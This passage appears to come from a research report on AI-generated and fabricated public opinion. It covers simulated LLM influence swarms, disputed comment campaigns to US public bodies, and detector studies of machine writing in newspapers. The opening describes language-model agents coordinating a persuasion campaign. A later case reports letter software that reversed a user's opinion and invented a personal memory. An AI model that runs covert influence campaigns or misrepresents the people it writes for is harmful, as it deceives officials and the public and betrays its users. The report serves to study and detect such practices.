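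The simulation is reasonable evidence about the operators, since those in a real AI swarm would also be language models. It shows that they can coordinate without a person directing them. It also casts some doubt on the idea that a swarm's posts would seem to come from many different people. On a measure of textual similarity, the operators' posts scored about 0.9, against 0.6 for the ordinary users' posts, and the operators' posts became slightly more alike as coordination increased. Nobody had told the operators to vary their style, but a campaign with posts this similar would be fairly easy to find.

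The figures for ordinary users are much weaker evidence, because they describe how one language model reacts to posts by another copy of itself rather than how people react. The same limitation applies to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), in which adding 80 opposing agents to a simulated network raised the share against abortion by 12.5% and against capitalism by 33.2%.

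Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested how closely simulated people resemble real ones. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, showed them Reddit comments on each and asked again. They then had six language models simulate each participant from that person's demographic details and personality scores.

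All six models failed to predict participants' final opinions unless the researchers gave them the participants' initial opinions. With that information, five of the six showed no overall lean in either direction, but their predictions for individuals were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The models' predicted opinions changed more often than people's did, but by less, and the models were bad at predicting which comments people would find convincing.

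The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the largest errors and a significant lean. All 50 agents in Orlando's simulation ran on it. His team also gave the ordinary users profiles and political leanings rather than measured starting opinions. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors can build up from one round to the next.

### Attention, time and opposition

Most participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. Conversations in the 2026 persuasion study lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is a long time to argue with a stranger online. If 1% of a population had such a conversation and moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would move by 0.13 points, and about 0.02 points would remain ten months later. A campaign could do better by concentrating on a few undecided people or talking to the same people repeatedly, but these experiments mostly measured a single exposure.

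Researchers have also usually asked for opinions within minutes of trying to persuade people. The follow-up after 5 to 10 months is an exception, and by then only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. But an effect that lasts that long is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

Hardly any participants in these experiments heard from the other side. Goldstein's readers saw an article arguing one side, and Hackenburg's participants talked to one persuader defending one position. In a real dispute over a regulation or a candidate, opponents respond, and they can use the same models. Their responses might cancel much of an argument's effect, but they would do less against a fake majority, because opponents who refute every argument in 10,000 letters still have to explain why 10,000 people seem to disagree with them.

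## Case reports: disputed letters and comments to public bodies in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, officials in California, North Carolina and Washington State received messages in the names of people who denied sending them. Campaigners and some news sites blamed AI. The denials are good evidence that somebody misused some of the names, though they seldom show how many. The evidence that a language model wrote the disputed messages is much weaker. The two clearest uses of AI in this period involved letter-writing services that real people chose to use.

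### The emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these two. It rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

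In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, DC, that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The newspaper's article, which GovTech reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, names Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, as the organiser. Klink had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored magazine article, but he did not answer questions about who paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

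CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". That works out at one email for every 25 people contacted, which is believable if they were already sympathetic. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that, according to Klink, CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. A supplier that guarantees a number has a motive to pad it, as lead generators did in the 2017 net neutrality campaign, but the motive alone doesn't show that CiviClick padded its numbers.

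The district's staff found some of the emails odd. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address. Both could have innocent explanations. A template meant for friendly board members could have gone to Nastri by mistake, and a company that relays messages for its users may well send them from its own address.

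### What five replies can show

To check whether the senders were genuine, the staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is 60%, but with a sample of five, the true figure could be much higher or lower. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in at least 95% of samples.

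The lower end is about 14.7%. If that share of the names were false, a random five would include three or more denials only 2.5% of the time. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.147³ × 0.853², or 2.3%, and the chance of four or five adds 0.2%. The upper end is about 94.7%, the share at which a random five would include three or fewer denials only 2.5% of the time.

The interval therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%. For 20,000 emails, that would be between 3,000 and 19,000 in the names of people who had not sent them. If all 172 people had replied and 60% had denied sending anything, the interval would have been about 52% to 67%.

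Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it was calculated as if the five were a random sample. The five chose to answer, and their choice may have depended on whether they had sent the email. With only 17 false names among the 172, the staff would still have received three denials and two confirmations if 18% of the people falsely named and 1.3% of the real senders had replied. With 163 false names, the result would have been the same if 1.8% of the people falsely named and 22% of the nine real senders had replied.

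The first version seems more natural, since people who discover that a stranger has used their name have a reason to write back. But someone who has never heard of the air district might just as easily delete its inquiry as a scam. Without assumptions about who replies, the check shows only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 people had not sent the email, and even this range assumes that the five who replied told the truth.

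The district correctly said it could not draw a definitive conclusion. The three denials are still a reason to investigate, and the two confirmations show that the campaign reached at least some people who agreed with it. About 250 people joined the board meeting in person or online, and many of them opposed the rules because of the cost. So some of the opposition was real, but nobody knows how much of it the emails represented.

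Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments, by Klink's count, and the US attorney for the area had threatened a legal challenge.

### How "AI-powered" became "AI-generated"

The replies don't show whether AI wrote the emails. The Los Angeles Times reported that CiviClick's platform had "generated" them, which could mean that a language model wrote them or, as lobbyists use the word, that the platform got people to send them. The newspaper added that it was "not clear how AI was deployed in the campaign".

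CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages, but Clevinger has since told the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media, which published Takemura's article, that it did not use them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of that denial. He gave no evidence against it, and nobody has published an analysis of the emails' wording that would help settle the question.

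Klink said in a statement that the campaign had made it easy for people "to voice their concerns directly to board members". The statement implies that these people agreed to write, but it doesn't explain why three said they had not.

Others dropped the uncertainty when they retold the story. The Los Angeles Times headline referred to comments from an "AI-powered platform", which GovTech changed to "AI-Generated Comments". Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments".

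By June 2026 the claim had reached the state legislature. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that these cases had prompted, describes the 20,000 emails as apparently AI-generated and omits Clevinger's denial. It also quotes a letter in which associations of cities and counties wrote that "many" people had told the air district they were unaware of the messages, although the actual number was three.

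No public inquiry has settled either question. Environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, and 22 state and local officials later made a similar request. Takemura found in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. The committee's analysis three months later describes the case at length but mentions no investigation.

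### Ten denials in the Bay Area

The evidence of identity misuse is stronger in a much smaller case, in which board members of the Bay Area Air District received emails calling for studies of the economic effects of the district's rules. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of these emails through a public records request. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Chronicle then found at least ten people who had not agreed to the emails sent in their names.

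Ten of the 85 emails, or 12%, were disputed. That is a minimum for the share that were fake, unlike the 60% from the South Coast replies, which depends on who chose to respond. Even if the other 75 emails were all genuine, the share would be below 12% only if some of the ten people were mistaken or lying. One of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, told the Chronicle that his email was "forged".

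The Common Sense Coalition, an industry association, ran the campaign through a platform called Speak4. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66, backs the coalition. The emails went directly to board members rather than into the public record of a rulemaking, so Clewis could hardly have found his without the records request.

The Sierra Club describes Speak4 as AI-powered, and Takemura notes that the firm advertises its AI capability, but neither offers evidence that AI wrote these emails. The emails also asked the air district to study the economic effects of its rules, which the law already requires. A language model might make that mistake, but a person could also have made the request deliberately, since the Sierra Club calls such requests a well-worn industry tactic for delaying rules.

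As in Los Angeles, it is unclear what most of the people named believed. Clewis objected to the forgery as an invasion of his privacy. Others might well have supported an economic study if asked.

### The pipeline emails in North Carolina

CiviClick had already been at the centre of a dispute in North Carolina. In July 2025 the seven commissioners of Forsyth County began receiving emails supporting the energy company Williams's plan to lay 24 miles of gas pipeline in the area. One commissioner, Dan Besse, estimated that there were 1,000 to 1,500 emails (Soraghan, 2025, *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*).

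Besse and the board's chairman, Don Martin, wrote back to some of the senders. Martin said the people he reached did not know what Transco (the pipeline's operator) was and wanted to know why he was emailing them. Besse told Carolina Political Review that he received only a handful of responses, all from people who denied sending the message (*A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired*, 2025). He found it unusual that nobody thanked him for replying.

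These replies have the same weakness as the five in California, because annoyed people may be more likely to respond. But Martin had seen earlier mass email campaigns in which people signed a prepared letter, and nobody had ever written back to deny signing. If annoyance at receiving a reply were the whole explanation, he should have seen at least an occasional denial before.

Williams gave two accounts of how the emails came about. An unnamed representative told Soraghan that residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page, after a chance to check the draft, and that some might have forgotten doing so. Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that the company had asked "groups" that supported natural gas to communicate with local officials, and that the senders had opted in.

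Besse asked whether they had opted in to this message. Atchie replied that they had done so "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure, meeting reliable energy needs". If he was right, at least some of the emails were fabricated comments, because a person who once agreed to support energy infrastructure has not consented to an email about a pipeline she has never heard of, even if she would have liked the pipeline.

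Atchie's version also better explains why one email supporting the pipeline came from the address "sexdemon@mocospace.com". Someone inventing local supporters would have chosen a more respectable address, so this one more likely came from an existing list that nobody had read carefully. The messages arrived at all hours, including 3 a.m., which suggested to Besse that individuals were not sending them one by one.

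Clevinger played down CiviClick's part, calling the company "a conduit" that another firm had used on behalf of Williams. Williams suggested that CiviClick could supply contact details for every sender, but Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked about that. Records of when each person agreed, and to what text, would have been much better evidence than the commissioners' emails.

The commissioners received nearly identical emails, which suggests that the person running the campaign used a template and either did not use CiviClick's AI message generator or used it very badly. CiviClick advertises the generator as a way to avoid such uniformity, claiming that its letters are 86% less likely to look like form emails to legislative staff. Carolina Political Review nevertheless concluded that Williams had paid for an AI service to deceive officials.

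The commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously in August to ask federal regulators to deny the pipeline a permit unless Williams resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Martin had demanded that the emails stop, and they stopped the same day.

### Washington State's 37,000 duplicates

The largest disputed campaign involved almost no writing. In February 2026, Washington's legislature held hearings on a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million a year. People who do not want to testify at a hearing can fill in an online form with their name, address and contact details and mark themselves "pro" or "con". Written testimony is optional. Nobody checks that the details are true, according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026).

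Before the House hearing on 24 February, more than 100,000 entries opposed the tax and fewer than 10,000 supported it or took another position. The names on the opposing side included Victoria Hunt, a state senator and a sponsor of the bill, and Adam Glickman, an official of a union that strongly supported it. Somebody entered Glickman's name at 4:32 a.m., when he says he was asleep.

The figure of 37,000 comes from Invest in Washington Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations*. The group, which campaigned for the tax, counted 15,573 duplicate entries for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing, or 37,824 in all. It had separately confirmed more than 100 cases of impersonation.

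A name can appear twice without being fake, because two people may share it or one person may resubmit the form, unsure whether it worked. Invest in Washington Now acknowledged that common names would account for some of the repeats but pointed out that certain names appeared 50 or even 100 times, which is much harder to explain innocently.

The legislature's own count was lower. April Berg, who chaired the House Finance Committee, told the hearing that staff had found over 19,000 duplicate records and that over 200 people were on the list without their knowledge, The Center Square reported. She said in FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* that staff had counted the duplicates with "a quick control f". A text search finds repeated names but cannot distinguish fraudulent entries from different people who share a name.

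Duplicate names do not explain why opposition so outnumbers support on the House list. Unmitigated Risk's *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, a post by a blogger critical of the bill, removes every repeated name from both sides. Opposition falls from about 110,000 to 91,000 and support from about 10,000 to 9,000, so the ratio stays close to ten to one.

Let's Go Washington, a group that campaigned against the tax, said it had verified 101,062 of 115,028 opposing entries for the House hearing, which leaves about 12% unverified. KVI (2026), a talk-radio station, reported the group's claim but not how it had verified the entries.

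The supporters' list also contained a suspicious run of entries. An earlier post, Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), identifies 934 entries in favour of the tax between 1 and 6 a.m. on 20 February, nearly 190 an hour, with no name repeated. The blogger gives two statistical arguments, one stronger than the other, that the entries came from a prepared list.

The weaker argument depends on an expected overlap that is far too high: that about 86% of the overnight names should also have appeared among the daytime entries. Only about 14% did, but a supporter who signs in once, at 3 a.m., has no reason to sign in again at noon, so overlap would come mainly from namesakes and repeat submissions. The opponents' overnight entries failed the same test on all five nights, which suggests the test is faulty.

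The other argument is that a batch of that size should have contained around 60 repeated names. The blogger estimated this from daytime entries, where some people had presumably pressed the button twice, so 60 may also be too high. Still, it is odd that none of the 934 people pressed it twice in the middle of the night.

KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) points out that sign-ins mostly measure how well interest groups can mobilise their supporters. The sign-ins therefore don't show how popular the tax was. Ninety thousand genuine opponents would be a little over 1% of the state's population. Invest in Washington Now cited polls showing over 60% support for the tax, while its opponents noted that voters had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times over the past century.

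The press nonetheless reported the affair as a story about AI. Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026) quotes evidence only of repeated names, late-night entries and entries in quick succession. In *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, Wilson (2026) wrote that the campaign appeared to be the first "driven by an artificial intelligence-backed system". But his article opens with examples of impersonation, in which the names of people like Hunt appeared without their consent.

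The timing of the sign-ins is the closest thing to evidence of automation. Invest in Washington Now argued that so many repeated names within seconds of one another suggested automated sign-in tools, according to GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition*. But entries also arrive seconds apart when thousands of people use a form on the same day. The form included a CAPTCHA, though paid workers can solve those by hand. Even if a program submitted some of the entries, it would not have needed a language model to fill in a name and tick "con".

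Berg's official statement, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (Washington State House Democrats, 2026), referred to potentially tens of thousands of "fraudulent or duplicate" entries and did not mention AI. The House clerk opened an inquiry. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The server's records could show whether many entries came from the same place, but the public list leaves out internet addresses.

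### Where AI certainly helped to write the letter

Nobody disputes that AI helped with the letters supporting Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group behind them, calls them "AI-assisted." Rachel Antell, an archival producer, wrote 14 words opposing the merger using software from Kelly's company, Influent, and got back a letter supporting it.

Kelly's group, Neighbors for Strong Communities, had been texting Californians that Paramount might leave the state unless Bonta settled his lawsuit against the deal. Its website then asked visitors to describe a time when they or someone close to them had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. Antell described no such experience, but according to The Contrarian, her draft still began a story about one: "I remember a time when finding consistent work felt impossible."

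The reversal of her opinion is the more startling error, but the invented memory could affect more letters. An opponent of the merger who reads the draft will notice that it asks for the wrong thing, while a supporter who types a few words and gets back a letter with the right conclusion has much less reason to check the rest. Bonta's office could then receive a letter that a real person agreed to send and that states her actual opinion, but includes an invented account of her unemployment.

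Kelly defends the software as simply helping people tell their "real" stories, and Antell confirms that users can review a draft first. Nothing goes out until the named person presses Send, which answers the charge of identity misuse but doesn't explain why the software supplied a story she had not told.

Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* accuses the group of inventing workers who favour the deal. Antell's draft doesn't support that charge, because she exists and never says she sent it. The charge of astroturfing is more plausible but unproven. The group's website names no founders or funders, and the group says Paramount does not fund it "directly", which leaves open indirect funding.

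Objector, a British service, openly uses AI to help people who already oppose a planning application. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a building near their home into a mosque. Objector scans an application for possible grounds for objection and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. It then writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee, according to a Guardian report quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

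A resident who uses Objector is a real person, agrees to the letter and presumably does object to the building next door. The letter is therefore AI-assisted rather than fabricated, even if software wrote every word. The stated reasons may not be the resident's own. For example, someone worried about noise might send a letter about drainage because the software ranked drainage higher. But planning consultants also choose the strongest objections for clients who can afford them.

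Experts cited by the Guardian worried that the volume of objections from such services, rather than any dishonesty in them, could bring the planning system to a halt. An objection that takes minutes to produce also gives councils weaker evidence that the resident cares.

The table separates what the evidence in each case establishes from what people have alleged and denied.

| Case | Shown | Alleged | Denied or disputed |
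|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast air district | More than 20,000 emails came through CiviClick; three of the five people who replied denied sending one | AI wrote the emails; many senders had not consented | CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign |
| Bay Area air district | At least ten people named on 85 emails denied consenting | Speak4's AI wrote the emails | — |
| North Carolina pipeline | The emails were nearly identical; several named senders denied sending them | Williams paid for AI-written emails | Williams says that residents chose to take part |
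| Washington State tax | Supporters of the tax were on the opposing list without their consent; thousands of names appeared more than once | All 37,824 duplicates were fake; AI was involved | Opponents say that more than 100,000 entries were genuine |
| Influent and Paramount | The software's draft reversed one visitor's opinion and invented a memory | The campaign is a front for Paramount | Kelly says the letters are AI-assisted and the campaign is independent |
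| Objector | The service writes planning objections for real residents | Large numbers of objections could overwhelm councils | — |

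## Text studies: machine writing in letters to editors and opinion pages

Newspaper editors usually check who sent a letter rather than how it was written. NNA Foundation's *Scrutinize letters during election season* advises American community papers to confirm every letter, preferably by phone, and to be wary of several letters from one email address. The Herald-Palladium in Michigan tries the post when it can't reach a letter writer by phone, and it doesn't print letters it can't verify, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Selected newspapers policies*.

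A phone call can confirm that the signer exists and sent the letter, but the signer may not mention that somebody else wrote it. Editors mostly find this out when they receive several copies of the same text. The editor of West Virginia's Weirton Daily Times (2020), for instance, rejected a batch of emails supporting charities because they all contained the same letter under different names.

In autumn 2003, as American support for the mission in Iraq was falling, local papers printed letters from hometown soldiers about their success in rebuilding the city of Kirkuk. According to The Olympian, a newspaper in Washington State, Gannett News Service found the same five paragraphs in 11 newspapers, signed by different members of one airborne battalion. The Olympian had received two copies and printed neither because it doesn't publish form letters, but an editor who received only one copy had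 nothing to compare it with.

CBS News' *Dubious Letters From GIs In Iraq* reports that six soldiers told Gannett they agreed with the letter but hadn't written it. A seventh, who was in hospital after a grenade attack, was surprised to learn that he had supposedly sent one. Another, Shawn Grueser, thought he had been helping with a press release. He shared the letter's view but told Gannett that the identical wording made it look "like you cheated on a test", CBS News reported.

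*Authenticity of GI Letters from Iraq in Doubt* (Hochberg, 2003) reports that the military described the letters as a spontaneous grassroots campaign. The battalion's commander said they had been his idea. All the soldiers Gannett reached were real, and most agreed with the text, but at least one had not consented. An AI-text detector would have correctly classified every letter as human-written, whereas the repetition across letters revealed the campaign.

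### How a detector scores one letter

The makers of a detector typically collect many texts by people and many by language models, then train a program to tell the two apart by their patterns of wording. The program gives each new text a score and labels it machine-written if the score is above a threshold the makers choose. A lower threshold catches more machine writing but wrongly flags more human writing.

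Detectors vary a lot in quality. Futurism reports that one labelled a passage from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* "100 percent AI generated", while another, Pangram, does well in head-to-head tests. Pangram sorts texts into human, AI and mixed.

Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead an editor if few letters are machine-written. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 letters and a language model wrote 2% of them, or 200. The detector catches 95% of those, which is 190. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 human letters, which is 98. People therefore wrote 98 of the 288 flagged letters, or 34%, though an editor who heard that the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human letters might expect that share to be 1%.

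The share of flagged letters that people actually wrote depends on both the detector's error rate and the share of all letters that are machine-written. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human letters, people would have written about 5% of the flagged ones. If it still wrongly flagged 1% of human letters but a model had written 20% of all the letters, people would have written about 4% of the flagged ones.

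A correct flag also doesn't show how much of a letter a machine wrote. Many people draft a letter themselves and ask ChatGPT to improve it, which may change 1% of the draft or 80%, as Matsubara (2025) points out in *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection*.

### Estimating the share in a whole collection

Detector errors do less harm when a researcher only wants to know how much of a collection is machine-written. In the example, the detector flagged 2.88% of the letters. A researcher who knows its error rates can subtract the 1% it would flag if people had written every letter, then divide by 94%, the difference between its 95% detection rate and its 1% false-positive rate. This gives the true share, 2%, but doesn't identify which letters are machine-written.

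Another method skips individual scores and works from word frequencies. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied it to consumer complaints, corporate press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly all of which people must have written.
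2. They had a language model reduce such texts to their main points and write them out again in full, which gave them machine-written texts on the same subjects.
3. They counted how often each word appeared in the human texts and in the machine ones.
4. For each later month or quarter, they calculated which mixture of the two would best explain the word counts in the new texts.

An invented example with one word shows how the last step works. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 11% of machine-written ones. If a share α of the new sentences is machine-written, the word should appear in 1% × (1 − α) + 11% × α of them. If it appears in 3%, α is 20%. A single word could become more common for other reasons, so the real calculation combines many words.

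Liang and his co-authors tested the method on mixtures of complaints in which they knew the share of machine-written text. It estimated 1.8% when the true share was zero, 12.2% when it was 10%, and 26.5% when it was 25%, so it overestimated by about two percentage points.

The complaints were filed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that oversees banks and lenders. The estimated machine share was 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, presumably all error, and rose to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Correcting for the known overestimate lowers the last figure to about 16%. Liang and colleagues still suggest reading their results as a lower bound, because the method can miss text that people edited heavily or that came from a model good at imitating human writing. Such missed text could also explain why growth slowed after 2023. Current models are much better than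 those of 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the share today.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for comments on proposed regulations. These complaints are the nearest substitute because members of the public write them to a government agency, which publishes them. But each complaint is about the writer's own dispute with a company, and the agency forwards it to that company, so most complainants probably want their problem fixed rather than a rule changed.

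The estimated share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates, at 19.9% against 17.4%. This may be because people who find formal writing hard were getting help with it. The method can't confirm that, because word frequencies would look the same if one company had filed machine-written complaints under stolen names.

### Letters to scientific journals

In summer 2025 Carlos Chaccour, a physician at the University of Navarra, and Matthew Rudd, a statistician at the University of the South, published a paper on malaria in the New England Journal of Medicine. Two days later an editor showed them a well-written letter raising "robust objections" (Science, *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI*, 2025). The letter cited Chaccour's earlier work for a claim that does not appear in it. Its author, a physician, had never published a letter before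 2025 but published 84 that year, on 58 topics, according to McGill University.

To find out how common this was, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, in *Robot pen pals*, downloaded the records of more than 730,000 letters to editors from 2005 to September 2025 from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They looked for authors whose output had grown abnormally and measured how unequally letters were spread among authors.

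A small group of authors together ranked in the bottom 5% for output until 2022 and in the top 5% in 2023–2025, largely displacing other letter writers. The group published letters in 1,930 journals. The Lancet printed 175 of them and the New England Journal of Medicine 122, according to *Pandora's Box*. One author published no letters in 2023 and 234 in 2024. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* reports that the number of authors publishing ten or more letters in their first year rose by 376% after generative AI became widely available.

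Chaccour and colleagues attribute the surge to generative AI because the surge began in 2023. The timing fits, and it seems unlikely that one doctor could write about 58 topics in a year without help. But the number of letters also jumped in 2013, when the database changed its indexing, and in 2020, during the pandemic. *Pandora's Box* states as fact that the prolific newcomers used chatbots, but the counts can't establish this or show what share of the letters a machine wrote.

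The journal letters have little to do with fabricated public opinion. Their writers mostly want a longer publication record, so they need to use their real names, and letters suit them because journals don't normally send letters to outside reviewers. Someone trying to sway the public would choose a publication with more readers than a hepatology journal. But the letters burden their recipients in a similar way. *Letter Mills* (Maier 2026) describes an AI-assisted critic who builds an elaborate mathematical objection on an assumption the criticized paper never made, and that paper's author has to work out what is wrong with the objection.

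### Machine writing on opinion pages

The largest study of newspapers is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram labelled 9.1% as AI-generated or mixed. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

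They also tested 44,803 opinion pieces that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal had published since August 2022. In summer 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of the three newspapers' opinion pieces but only 0.71% of their news articles. It labelled most of the flagged opinion pieces "mixed" rather than "AI". Most of the authors with flagged work were guest contributors, especially politicians, executives and scientists. Veteran columnists had almost no flagged pieces.

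Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so it matters how they checked the detector. They ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about three of the 3,420 opinion pieces from summer 2025. It flagged about 156, so the total is fairly trustworthy, unless people have since begun to write more like chatbots.

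It is less clear how much machine writing Pangram missed. On a sample of 1,000 articles, a second detector agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels. Only seven of 200 flagged news articles disclosed AI use to readers.

A year later, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran a month's guest pieces from the same three papers through Pangram, which labelled 10 of the 310 as AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% in total. That is more than three times the 2025 share, but the earlier figure also included staff columnists, so the two aren't directly comparable. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, reports that the news site New York Focus tested 43 opinion pieces by New York politicians and that Pangram flagged most of them as at least partly AI.

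The table compares the main results. The word-frequency figures are estimated shares of sentences, while the Pangram figures are shares of articles with at least some flagged text.

| Texts | Date of estimate | Method | Estimated machine share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 687,241 consumer complaints | August 2024 | Word frequencies | 17.7% | Liang and colleagues |
| 537,413 corporate press releases | September 2024 | Word frequencies | 16.5% or 23.8%, depending on the distributor | Liang and colleagues |
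| 15,919 United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | Word frequencies | 13.7% | Liang and colleagues |
| Job advertisements by small firms | October 2023 | Word frequencies | About 5–10% | Liang and colleagues |
| 186,507 newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | Pangram | 9.1% | Russell and colleagues |
| 3,420 opinion pieces in three national papers | Summer 2025 | Pangram | 4.6% | Russell and colleagues |
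| 310 guest opinion pieces in the same papers | August 2026 | Pangram | 16% | Albergotti |
| More than 730,000 letters to scientific journals | 2005–2025 | Counts of letters per author | None given | Chaccour and colleagues |

Readers' letters to newspapers are missing from the table, because nobody seems to have published an estimate for them.

### Real authors, machine text

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an op-ed by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's bond policy. Pangram, an AI-text detector, labelled it 100% AI. Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI, as he does for everything he writes, and compared it to using a calculator. The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, replied that "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion", according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire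 flex* (2026). Pangram's label was correct, but the op-ed had a real author who approved every word and meant what it said.

Prominent people have long put their names to other people's writing. *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026) observes that many opinion pieces, like major political speeches, are not the work of the people credited with them. A ghostwriter talks to the signer first, and a chatbot that works from the signer's notes in effect does the same.

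Some authors dispute what a detector's flag means. In August, the Washington Post published an essay by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, that Pangram labelled 100% AI. Schnell told Albergotti that he had written it from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He is from Venezuela and pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against people whose first language isn't English.

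In November 2026, the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert argued in the New York Times against cutting off relatives over politics. The AI detector Pangram found that more than 70% of the piece appeared to be AI-generated. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Pangram also gave several of his other articles scores above 90%. Alpert denies using AI at all. The extra flags add less evidence than they would if the detector's errors were random, because a detector that misreads a writer's style once will probably misread it again. The dispute is over who wrote the text, not whether Alpert exists or believes it.

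### Writers who did not exist

In May 2023 the Irish Times published an opinion piece accusing Irish women who wear fake tan of cultural appropriation. The author was supposedly Adriana Acosta-Cortez, a 29-year-old healthcare administrator from Ecuador living in north Dublin. People on social media began to question whether her name and photograph belonged to a real person, and the paper removed the piece that afternoon, according to ITV's *Irish Times apology over apparent artificial intelligence composed article* (2023). The editor, Ruadhán Mac Cormaic, apologised and said the paper had been deliberately deceived.

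Somebody submitted an article about fake tan as a hoax, and people strongly believed that AI had generated it, according to Business Post's *AI-generated fake tan article was submitted as a ‘hoax’*. The article presented its accusation as an invented immigrant's view of Irish society. This false identity would have misled readers just as much if the hoaxer had written every word without AI.

In November 2025 four publications, including the Guardian, removed articles by a freelance journalist called Victoria Goldiee after an investigation by The Local, a Toronto magazine, according to Press Gazette. The removals show that editors had lost confidence in the articles, but not that Goldiee was made up. In a clearer case of invention, from February 2026, the publisher of a network of gaming sites that included The Escapist fired human staff and replaced them with AI writers who had fake photographs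 and biographies.

More such submissions may follow. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, from October 2026, describes an influx of AI-written pitches to editors, including those at science publications. A pitch is easier to fake than a finished article because it gives an editor less to check.

### What newspapers do about AI-written letters

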